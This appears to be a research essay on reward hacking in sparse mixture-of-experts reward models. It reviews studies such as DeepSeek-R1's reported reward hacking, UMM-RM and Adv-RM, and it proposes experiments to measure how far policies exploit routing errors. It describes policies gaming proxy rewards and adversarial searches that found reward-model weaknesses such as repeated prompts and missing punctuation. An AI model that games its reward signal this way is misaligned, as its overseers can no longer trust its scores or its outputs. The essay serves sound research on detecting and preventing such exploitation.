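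Shang and colleagues also show that some errors do no harm. An error that leaves an answer's score below the policy's average usually has little effect, because training would not have favoured that answer anyway. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. In one of their examples, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the mediocre answer is initially much more likely than the best, the policy concentrates on it and stalls. If the mediocre answer is scored −1 instead, the policy learns the best one without stalling. A route flip that lowers a score might therefore do no damage, but one of the same size could be harmful if it raises a bad answer's score above the average.

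To test the theory, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores mistakes when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, so the theorem about rare answers has not yet proved useful for choosing a reward model.

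### Random noise and errors with a pattern

A policy can learn from an error it samples only if the error recurs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers, which mark answers right or wrong. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property, such as the format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

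If a verifier accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones at random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, right answers keep 70% of their expected advantage over wrong ones, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction.

The same reasoning applies to a reward model's scores. Suppose routing adds patternless errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points per answer, and a certain phrase raises the score of any answer containing it by 0.05 points. Over 16 different answers containing the phrase, the average of the patternless errors has a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the bonus. Over 1,600 such answers, it falls to 0.005 while the bonus stays at 0.05, so a small consistent error can matter more than a much larger patternless one.

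Apart from rounding and any batch effects, a scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors average out only over different answers. If the policy has narrowed to a few nearly identical answers and training returns to the same prompts, the same errors recur. A jump that looked like noise early in training could then act as a systematic error.

Experiments with verifiers support the distinction, although none of them involved routing. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced controlled errors into the rewards for arithmetic problems. Systematically rejecting correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Across their experiments, the outcome depended on the pattern of the errors, not the overall error rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more optimistically that noise mainly slows learning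 as long as the reward remains informative. But it also notes that language models used as verifiers make errors that are neither uniform nor independent, for example by favouring an answer because of its position. The average size of a sparse reward model's routing errors would therefore be of little use for judging its exploitability without some measure of how consistently the same cue produces them.

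### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even when errors have no pattern, if a few of them are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. A policy can then get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and producing answers that are no better on average.

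Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the policy raises the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the share with errors above 1 million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but takes only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, such as $e^{-t}$, raising the share with errors above 1,000 to 1% would take about 10 nats.

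Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search cannot rule out heavy tails because there are too many possible texts to check. Nobody appears to have published similar measurements for a sparse reward model.

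Routing alone seems unlikely to produce unbounded errors, because gate weights are bounded and many networks rescale the final state before passing it to the scoring head. Bounded scores, such as a generative judge's ratings from 1 to 5, cannot have heavy-tailed errors. They therefore rule out this particular failure, but ordinary overoptimization is still possible.

A less extreme problem arises when the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and are zero for all other answers. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, stronger selection on the score lowers average quality, because the highest scores come mostly from mediocre answers with large positive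 errors. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, those above 2 average 0.57, and those above 3 average 0.34.

A sparse reward model could produce this pattern, even if no expert were biased, if mediocre answers often reached a poorly trained expert and the best ones seldom did. The earlier conclusion that random noise only wastes optimization therefore depends on the noise being similar for good and bad answers. The danger is greatest for best-of-$n$, which keeps the single answer whose score the noise may have raised. Reinforcement learning generalizes from many answers, so more of the noise averages out.

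### Two laboratory reports

*DeepSeek-R1* appears to contain the clearest published case of a policy exploiting a sparse reward model. Its helpfulness reward model was a sparse model with roughly 660 billion parameters. It had the same architecture as R1, plus a head that outputs a score. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3 labeled each pair by comparing the answers four times in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length.

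These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. As training continued, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. DeepSeek restricted preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training against them might lead to reward hacking.

Codeforces is an independent check, but it isn't a gold reward for helpfulness. A policy rewarded for helpful summaries could lose programming skill without exploiting any error in the score. DeepSeek attributes the problem to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model and does not mention routing. It also trained no policy against a dense reward model for comparison, so the result shows that a very large sparse reward model can fail but doesn't show that its experts caused the failure.

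Training went better in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, where the policy trained against the sparse generative judge described in the opening section. The policy's responses quickly became longer, but NVIDIA does not count this as reward hacking, because most of the added length was in the policy's reasoning and the judge received only the final answer. A bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt then cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

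The finished policy scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard-V2, a set of open-ended prompts judged by GPT-4.1, against 57.8 for a Qwen3 model of similar size. This is an outside check on quality, but it was made only at the end of training, so it cannot show whether quality had peaked earlier. The models compared also differ in many other ways, and NVIDIA reports no training run with a dense reward model.

*DMoERM* tracked a gold reward during policy training, using a larger reward model to supply it. Over 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, its design maintained a higher gold reward than other ways of combining reward models at the same KL divergence, averaged over three runs. Every expert scored every answer, as in the paper's best-of-$n$ test, so the result applies to combining experts, not to switching between them.

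### UMM-RM: train with experts, then merge them

Of these studies, only *UMM-RM* compares a token-level sparse reward model with dense ones under policy training. Fu and Xue start with a small dense language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. In each layer they convert, they copy the feed-forward network into one shared expert and seven routed experts. The shared expert supplies 75% of the layer's output, and the router chooses two, four or six of the routed experts to supply the rest. After training on preferences, they merge all the experts into one dense layer by averaging them with learned weights.

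The main experiments used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and the preference datasets described earlier. Fu and Xue trained policies using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and checked them with a 13-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 2. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher in held-out pairs.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | WebGPT |
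|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Ensemble, mean | 57.1% | 55.0% | 51.4% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 55.4% | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 58.0% | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Unmerged, 2 active experts | 59.8% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| Unmerged, 4 active experts | 58.2% | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Unmerged, 6 active experts | 57.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| Merged, 2 active experts | 56.4% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
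| Merged, 4 active experts | 58.0% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Merged, 6 active experts | 58.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |

Nearly all the improvement over the dense model was there before merging. Merging changed the average accuracy across the three datasets by −0.7 percentage points with two active experts, −0.1 with four and +1.0 with six. All but one of the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test pairs per dataset. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, and the effect of merging is too small to distinguish from chance.

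The weak dense baseline is a bigger problem, and it isn't limited to TinyLlama. A dense model built on Pythia also did no better than guessing on average. Only the dense model built on Qwen2.5, which has 0.5 billion parameters, clearly beat chance on two datasets, and the best merged model beat it there by just 1.4 and 1.2 points. The large gains in the table may therefore be due to failed dense training, so they aren't good evidence that experts improve a reward model that already works.

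The gold scores during policy training bear more directly on exploitability. Fu and Xue report that the merged model consistently earned higher gold scores than the unmerged one with both four and six active experts. They conclude that sparse experts alone do not reliably suppress reward hacking. The plotted curves fit this account for four experts. For six, the unmerged model's gold score generally kept rising, while the merged model's peaked and then fell. That fall is a sign of overoptimization, so in that respect the six-expert result favours the unmerged model, which kept its router, even though its scores were lower.

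The weight of the shared expert also mattered. With six active experts, Fu and Xue tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.75 (their default) and 0.9, and the merged model's gold score was highest at 0.5 and lowest at 0.9. They suggest that too large a share leaves too little diversity among the experts. In an unmerged model, lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 would double the routed experts' share of the output, and so double how much the output changes when a route flips. The best weight for a merged model may therefore be a poor choice for one with a router.

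As an outside check, GPT-4.1 nano compared the trained policies' answers on AlpacaFarm prompts, with ties allowed. The next table gives the win rate of the policy trained with the merged model minus its loss rate, in percentage points. Each ensemble had four members.

| Opponent | 2 active experts | 4 active experts | 6 active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the dense model | +0.8 | +6.7 | +13.1 |
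| Policy before PPO | +0.1 | +1.9 | +4.5 |
| Policy trained with the ensemble mean | not tested | −5.3 | +4.4 |
| Policy trained with the ensemble minimum | not tested | +17.3 | +16.8 |
| Policy trained with the disagreement penalty | not tested | +6.9 | +10.2 |

The second row shows that even the best merged model improved the policy only slightly over its starting point. Much of its lead over the dense model in the first row is therefore probably because training against the dense model made the policy worse. The judge never compared policies trained with merged and unmerged models, so the only evidence on how those two differ comes from the gold model.

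### How far the six-expert result goes

The unmerged model is hardly sparse, since six of its seven routed experts are active. The routed experts supply 25% of the layer's output, so the last one chosen supplies at most about 4%, and a flip can change the output by at most that fraction of the difference between two experts. The limit is about 6% with four active experts and 12.5% with two. A rising gold score under these conditions shows that a policy did not quickly exploit a nearly complete mixture of eight networks, but it is weak evidence about models that choose 6 experts from 384.

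The two results are at most weak evidence that routing is harmful. Switching between experts could explain them: at four active experts, merging removes a meaningful amount of switching and helps, while at six there is little switching to remove, and merging only loses the experts' ability to respond differently to different tokens. But merging should then help most at two active experts, the sparsest setting, and Fu and Xue claim no advantage in gold score there. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain why the result changes between four and six.

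The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably understates how much every policy exploited them. This matters less for choosing between merged and unmerged models, because there is no reason to expect a dense gold model to share an error caused by one particular route.

Concerns about the experiment's size and settings are harder to dismiss. Reward models of about 1 billion parameters that are right less than 61% of the time make many errors that a policy can exploit, even if routing adds none. Using the same training settings for dense and sparse models may also have favoured one of them, and using the same KL coefficient does not guarantee equal optimization. If merging halves the gaps between scores, the policy trains as though the coefficient had doubled.

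### Merging as a defence

Merging removes the router, which eliminates all route flips and any dependence on expert capacity. The merged model is about the size of the original dense one, so scoring avoids the extra computation of running several experts or an ensemble. Merging cannot remove a bias that all the experts learned.

Merging experts by averaging their weights preserves more of what they learned when the experts are similar. For example, suppose a tiny expert computes $v\max(0, ux)$. If one expert has $u = v = 1.1$ and another has $u = v = 0.9$, their outputs at $x = 1$ are 1.21 and 0.81, which average 1.01. Averaging the weights gives $u = v = 1$ and almost the same output, 1.00. If instead one expert has $u = v = 1$ and the other has $u = v = -1$, their outputs at $x = 1$ are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the merged expert has $u = v = 0$ and always outputs 0.

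The experts in *UMM-RM*, which train only briefly after being copied, are probably close to the first case. Averaging the experts of a model that was already sparse in pretraining, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, would probably destroy much of what they learned. A developer with such a reward model could instead train a dense model to reproduce its scores. This would also remove the router, but the dense model might copy any routing errors that are consistent enough to learn, and those are the errors a policy could exploit.

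## How to test whether a policy exploits the routing

Nobody appears to have trained policies against sparse and dense reward models of matched size and then checked how much of the extra reward came from the routing. The experiment proposed here would do that. Its parts come from published work, mostly on dense reward models and text-generating language models.

### Which models to compare

The choice of dense baseline can determine which architecture looks better. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained small language models on simple stories. The sparse model stored 21.1 million parameters and used 14.8 million of them per token. Its validation loss was 1.579, lower than that of a dense model with 14.9 million parameters (1.655) but higher than that of one with 21.1 million (1.561). The order was the same for all three random seeds. *Equifinality in Mixture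 of Experts* (2026) found the same pattern in another language model.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, found that a sparse language model can outperform a dense one with the same total parameters, training compute and data, provided that its share of active parameters falls within a certain range. A sparse model uses less compute per token, so it processes more tokens for the same total compute. Li and colleagues kept the data equal by reusing it, although repetition hurt sparse models more than dense ones in experiments by Jha and colleagues.

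A fair test therefore needs both dense baselines. The dense model in *UMM-RM* did not match the unmerged sparse model on either count, and the sparse model took 2.39 times as long to score a batch.

One starting checkpoint cannot supply every model, because the two dense baselines differ in size. Two sets of models get around this.

| Set | Reward model | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
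| Pretrained separately on the same text | Sparse | Reference for this set |
| | Dense, same active parameters | Experts at equal computation per token |
| | Dense, same total parameters | Routing at equal storage |
| | Sparse, with a different $k$, balancing loss or expert capacity | Which part of the routing matters |
| Copied from one dense checkpoint | Dense | Reference for this set |
| | Sparse, with copied experts and $k = 1$ | Routing at equal computation and with the same starting weights |
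| | Merged from that sparse model | Removal of the router after training |

With $k = 1$ and no shared expert, each token passes through one copy of the original feed-forward network, so all three models in the second set use almost the same number of parameters per token. A route flip also replaces the layer's whole expert output, so any harm from routing is most likely to show up in this set. For the first set, a group could start with the checkpoints Li and colleagues published from their experiments with models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters, and pretrain any missing sizes.

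Jha and colleagues point out that changing $k$ alone also changes the number of active parameters. Splitting the experts into smaller ones and raising $k$ in proportion avoids this. For example, a layer with 8 experts of width 1,024 and $k = 2$ has the same total and active width as one with 16 experts of width 512 and $k = 4$.

All the models train on the same preference pairs, but each gets its own search over batch size, learning rate and dropout, with the same number of trials. Zoph and colleagues found that sparse and dense models can need nearly opposite settings. The group picks the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs and continues only once the dense baselines clearly beat chance. Repeating the comparison with only 5,000 pairs would test whether scarce data hurts sparse models more than dense ones.

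### Comparing at equal KL

Best-of-$n$ sampling gives the cleanest comparison, because the distance from the starting policy depends mainly on $n$. Give each possible answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, from the lowest score to the highest. A random answer has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

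For $n = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats. The formula does not depend on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score gives a reward model no advantage.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the true divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound by another route. For example, if there are only two possible answers, equally likely, and the reward model scores one higher, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ becomes. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 16$ and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the error is at most about 0.005 nats, so the formula is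 safe to use for long answers.

For short answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses $\varepsilon$, the starting policy's probability of the chosen answer. With $q = (1-\varepsilon)^n$, it is

$$q\Big(\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\Big) + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the two-answer example this gives 0.69 for $n = 16$, which is correct. Ties cause a similar problem. A generative judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 gives many of them the same top rating, and choosing among those at random moves the policy less than the formula implies. The group could use the judge's average rating over several runs, which would produce fewer ties.

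Duan and colleagues tested dense reward models by sampling answers to 1,000 prompts and taking $n$ up to 405, or about 5 nats. Sampling 1,024 answers per prompt extends the range to 5.9 nats. Every reward model scores the same pool of about a million answers, so differences between prompts affect all the models alike.

Best-of-$n$ cannot replace policy training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-$n$, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ results well but is not enough to predict the outcome of policy training.

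The group keeps the starting policy, prompts and optimizer the same across policy runs and saves checkpoints throughout. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) pools the points from all seeds, sorts them into buckets by KL, and plots the mean and spread of gold reward in each bucket. With this method, a run that has many points in one bucket counts too heavily in that bucket's results. To avoid this, the group can measure each run's gold reward at fixed KL distances, such as 5, 10 and 20 nats, and then average across runs. Best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning use KL differently, so the group compares architectures only within one method.

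### A gold standard with other errors

Unlike in *UMM-RM*, the gold model should not learn from the preference data used to train the reward models. The synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues avoids this problem and suits a first run. Coste and colleagues explain that its gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because it imitates human preferences, which no finite network captures fully. But the setup leaves out human annotators' biases, which are central to the claim that shared errors matter most.

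The main experiment therefore uses human preference data and judges that were not trained on it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies were synthetic, and uses GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. It would be safer to use two judges from different model families, and to have people compare a random sample of answers without knowing which policy wrote them. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic for reward hacking in best-of-$n$ selection, also requires independent ground truth.

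An average gold score can still miss a failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer, using a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6. A similar test for language models could include questions with checkable answers, train one set of policies on correctness alone, and count habits such as lists, hedging and repetition separately from quality.

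### How much of the reward came from the routes

If a policy has exploited the routing, its answers should lose part of their unearned score when the same reward model scores them through other experts. Let $r$ be the ordinary score of an answer and $g$ its gold reward. Let $m(g)$ be the average score that the reward model gives to the starting policy's answers of the same gold quality. The excess proxy reward of the trained policy is the average of $r - m(g)$ over its answers. After changing the routes, the group recomputes both parts:

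$$E = \overline{r - m(g)}, \qquad E' = \overline{r' - m'(g)}, \qquad \text{share due to routing} = \frac{E - E'}{E}.$$

Suppose the trained policy's answers average 3.0 and the starting policy's answers of equal quality average 1.8, an excess of 1.2. With altered routes, the averages are 2.5 and 1.6, so the excess falls to 0.9 and the share is (1.2 − 0.9) / 1.2 = 25%. Dividing the trained policy's drop of 0.5 by 1.2 would have given 42%, which is too high because rerouting also lowers the average for ordinary answers by 0.2. As in Gu's four-run experiment, the share is a ratio of totals, and it is meaningless when the excess is close to zero.

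The group can change the routes in three ways. The simplest is to randomize the close calls. Yoon and colleagues drew their alternative routes by adding random (Gumbel) noise to the router scores and taking the new top $k$. If the noise has scale $\tau$, an expert just below the cutoff overtakes the one just above it, across a router margin of $\Delta$, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}}.$$

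Yoon and colleagues used $\tau = 1$, which swaps two experts 48% of the time at a margin of 0.1 and 27% at a margin of 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, those figures fall to 27% and 0.005%, so only near ties change. The model recomputes the gate weights after each draw.

Averaging the score over 32 such draws removes most of the random variation from routing. If an answer was rewarded because of a lucky set of experts, its original score will be higher than this average. The group should run the test on fresh answers from the trained policy, because answers that best-of-$n$ selected for their high scores will tend to score lower when rescored, even if the policy has learned nothing about the routes.

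Fixing the routes works best for testing a particular habit, such as the trained policy often adding a certain phrase. The group scores an answer with and without the phrase, records the experts chosen for the words that both versions share, and then swaps those choices between the two versions.

| Text | Routes recorded without the phrase | Routes recorded with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | 1.0 | 1.2 |
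| With the phrase | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The phrase adds 0.8 points. Keeping the phrase but restoring the other words' original routes removes 0.3 points, or 38% of the gain. This measures only the phrase's effect on how the reward model routes those other words. If the phrase's own words are routed to an expert that tends to raise the score, randomizing or averaging their routes will detect that effect.

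### When the intervention distorts the score

Forcing a token through an expert can change the score for reasons unrelated to exploitation. The expert may receive inputs unlike those it learned from, and the forced choice may give it too much weight. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, demonstrated the weight problem in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They forced selected experts into use by adding 8 to their router scores. The router's top-ranked expert normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, but the forced experts had about 0.96. In a reward model, an intervention like that would nearly replace the layer's output with the forced expert's output.

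They then controlled the weight. An expert associated with religious words made such words 3.45 times as likely as normal when its weight was close to natural, but had no effect at a much lower weight. Random experts did not make these words more likely. Because both the choice of expert and its weight matter, a reward-model experiment should run once with the original gate weights and once with recalculated ones.

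Applying the same intervention to answers that no policy has optimized tests whether it distorts the reward model. If rerouting lowers accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 75% to 65%, it has damaged the reward model, and a fall in the trained policy's scores is only weak evidence that the policy exploits the routing. Subtracting $m'(g)$ corrects for an average shift in scores, but not for damage that is worse on unusual text.

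Two further checks take little work. The group can force each answer through its own recorded experts, and if the score differs at all from the original, the software has a fault. The group can also swap in random experts that the router uses about as often as the ones they replace, or whose outputs are about as large, as Athmaram and colleagues did. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) uses a similar control in models that process images and text, giving randomly chosen experts the same boost as the experts under study.

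A generative judge writes its rating as a digit, which could stay the same even when the probabilities of the possible ratings change. When Athmaram and colleagues steered their model towards experts associated with money, the probability of money words rose to 3.6 times its level under random steering, but the model did not write more of them. The group should therefore record the probability of every rating and compare the probability-weighted averages.

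### Rewrites, batches and expert use

Rewriting an answer without changing its meaning shows how sensitive the score is before any policy exploits it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting to a standard benchmark and tested ten leading reward models. In mathematics problems, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers could cut ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found, by contrast, that reward models' preferences survived when a language model paraphrased every answer. The type of rewriting may explain the difference. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on chat by 5.0 points, while the other changes lowered it by 15.9.

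The best rewrites for a routing test keep most of the original words and make only small changes, such as adding extra spaces around punctuation or a meaningless string at the end. Testers can then match the words between versions and count route flips directly, which they can't do with a full paraphrase. Wu and colleagues mainly measure rankings, because putting quotation marks around both answers in a pair might fairly lower their scores but should affect them equally.

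*Poolwise* (2026) rewords prompts and measures both the mean absolute shift in score, which ignores direction, and the mean signed shift, which keeps it. If a rewrite moves half of the scores up by 0.3 and half down by 0.3, the absolute shift is 0.3 but the signed shift is zero, so a policy has no general rule to learn. A rewrite that raises the score by 0.1 on every prompt is more dangerous because a policy can learn to use it. If restoring the original routes removes the shift, routing caused it. Averaging over paraphrases is an incomplete remedy, since *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that it only partly stabilized reward models that score robot behaviour from a written instruction.

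To test for batch effects, the group scores the same 1,000 answers 20 times, in random batches each time, and records each answer's position in its batch. It does this with and without a cap on expert capacity, and also scores the answers with a dense model to measure the effect of rounding. When Gu ran a language model repeatedly, the results matched exactly within one process but varied slightly between processes, so all 20 runs should take place in the same process.

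Expert use is easy to log. If an expert processes 0.2% of the tokens in the preference data and 3% of those in the trained policy's answers, its share has grown 15-fold, and the reward model now relies on an expert that received little preference training. But any policy that changes its style will change the routing. The group should therefore run the same sparse reward model on answers from a policy trained against the dense model. A similar shift in expert use for those answers would mean that the first policy was not responding to the routing.

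The same records can also be used to predict whether a policy will exploit the routing. Luo and colleagues reason that training makes an outcome more common when it scores above the outcomes it competes with, and they can compare those scores using only the starting policy. On a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements the policy would exploit. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The group testing a sparse reward model could sort the starting policy's answers by how many tokens reach each rarely used expert. If answers that use one of these experts heavily score above others of equal gold quality, the group would predict that training will make them more common.

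### Searching for answers that the reward model overrates

An ordinary policy may fail to find an error that exists. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy to look for such errors. It needs a target reward model $R_1$ and a second one, $R_2$, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy maximizes

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

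where $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's answers. An attack succeeds if the target prefers the new answer to an ordinary one and an independent judge prefers the ordinary one.

Human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% on NVIDIA's 70-billion one and 79% on its 340-billion one. All three models are dense, and each had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked poorly or not at all on the others. Adding about 1,000 of the attack answers to the training data as rejected examples made the reward models harder to attack, and after two rounds the search for attacks no longer succeeded.

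Success rates near 100% can't distinguish between architectures. The number of training steps until half of the attacks succeed would be more informative, as would the KL divergence at that point. A flaw in the second reward model, $R_2$, could also distort the search. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so lowering $R_2$ by one point increases the objective as much as raising $R_1$ by about ten. The search therefore mostly looks for answers that score poorly under $R_2$ and acceptably under $R_1$.

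A balanced design runs four searches, all with reward models trained on the same preferences.

| Target | Second reward model | What the search looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | Answers that only the sparse model overrates |
| Dense | Sparse | Answers that only the dense model overrates |
| Dense | Dense, another seed | Ordinary differences between dense models |
| Sparse | Sparse, another seed | Differences between sparse models |

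If attacks on the sparse model succeed sooner than attacks with the two models' roles swapped, and rerouting removes much of their score, the routing is a real weakness. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot measure errors that both reward models share. The search also has an advantage over a normal policy, because $R_2$ steers it towards disagreement between the models. In their synthetic test, Adv-RM succeeded on every held-out prompt, while a policy that had trained for too long succeeded on 8%.

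Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a method that needs no second reward model. They train a policy on reversed preferences so that it writes bad answers. At each step, they choose one of its most likely next tokens that the reward model scores highly, with a term that keeps the text fluent. Two other language models check that the result is bad. They tested the method on dense reward models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The method can also find shared errors. Because it compares several continuations at every token, it might also be good at finding jumps in a sparse model's score.

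### How many runs, and what would count against each position

Three seeds per model, a common number, are too few, because an exact permutation test comparing three runs with three cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. Luo and colleagues used this test to compare five training runs per reward and obtained $p = 0.008$, the smallest value possible with five against five. With eight against eight, the smallest possible value is 0.0002. For a claim about architecture, the eight runs on each side should use eight separately trained reward models, with one policy trained against each, because eight policies trained against one reward model would only provide evidence about that model.

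Bukharin and colleagues used 224 hours on A100 chips to train one 8-billion-parameter reward model and a policy against it. At that rate, eight runs for each of the six main models would take roughly 11,000 hours, not counting pretraining and tuning.

If routing matters little, the reward models should show almost no difference, but a small, noisy experiment could also miss a real one. The group should therefore set a margin in advance for what counts as a negligible difference, for example 0.1 standard deviations of the starting policy's gold reward. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.05 in those units, eight runs per model give a 95% interval of about ±0.05 for the difference, which is narrow enough. If it is 0.1, the same precision takes about 31 runs per model.

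Gold rewards can also be equal because two effects cancel. Extra capacity might raise the sparse model's result by 0.1 while exploitable routes lower it by 0.1. The rerouting test would detect this, so its result should be a main outcome alongside gold reward. With 96 text sequences, Gu's 95% interval for the routing share ran from 20% to 41%. If reward scores vary about as much, 1,000 answers would narrow the interval to about ±3 percentage points.

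The thresholds in this table are suggestions, and the group would have to fix its own before training.

| Measurement | Routing makes exploitation easier | Routing makes it harder | Shared errors matter more | Runs and samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at equal KL, sparse against dense with the same active parameters | Lower, or falls sooner | Higher peak, later fall | Within 0.1 standard deviations | 8 reward models each, 1,000 prompts |
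| Gold reward, sparse with $k = 1$ against its merged version | Merged is higher | Sparse is higher | About equal | 8 each, 1,000 prompts |
| Share of excess reward that rerouting removes | Above 10% | Near zero | Near zero | 8 policies, 1,000 fresh answers each |
| Sparse-trained policy's gain on a dense model's score | Smaller than between two dense seeds | At least as large | About the same | The same answers |
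| Signed score shift after rewriting | Larger than in dense models, and smaller with the original routes | Smaller than in dense models | Similar in both | 1,000 answers, 8 rewrites |
| Score changes in shuffled batches | Depend on position when capacity has a cap | Negligible | Negligible beside shared biases | 1,000 answers, 20 batches |
| Use of rarely trained experts | Grows mainly in policies trained against the sparse model | No growth that raises the score | Similar growth under both reward models | 8 policies of each kind |
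| Adv-RM steps until half of the attacks succeed | Fewer against sparse models | More against sparse models | About equal | 8 searches per pairing, 500 answers checked by people |
| **Result that would refute the position** | Gold reward no lower than the dense model's, and a routing share whose whole interval is below 5% | Gold reward no higher than that of the dense model with the same active parameters, after separate tuning | A gold difference clearly beyond the margin, or a routing share whose whole interval is above 10% | Both main outcomes, at the sizes above |
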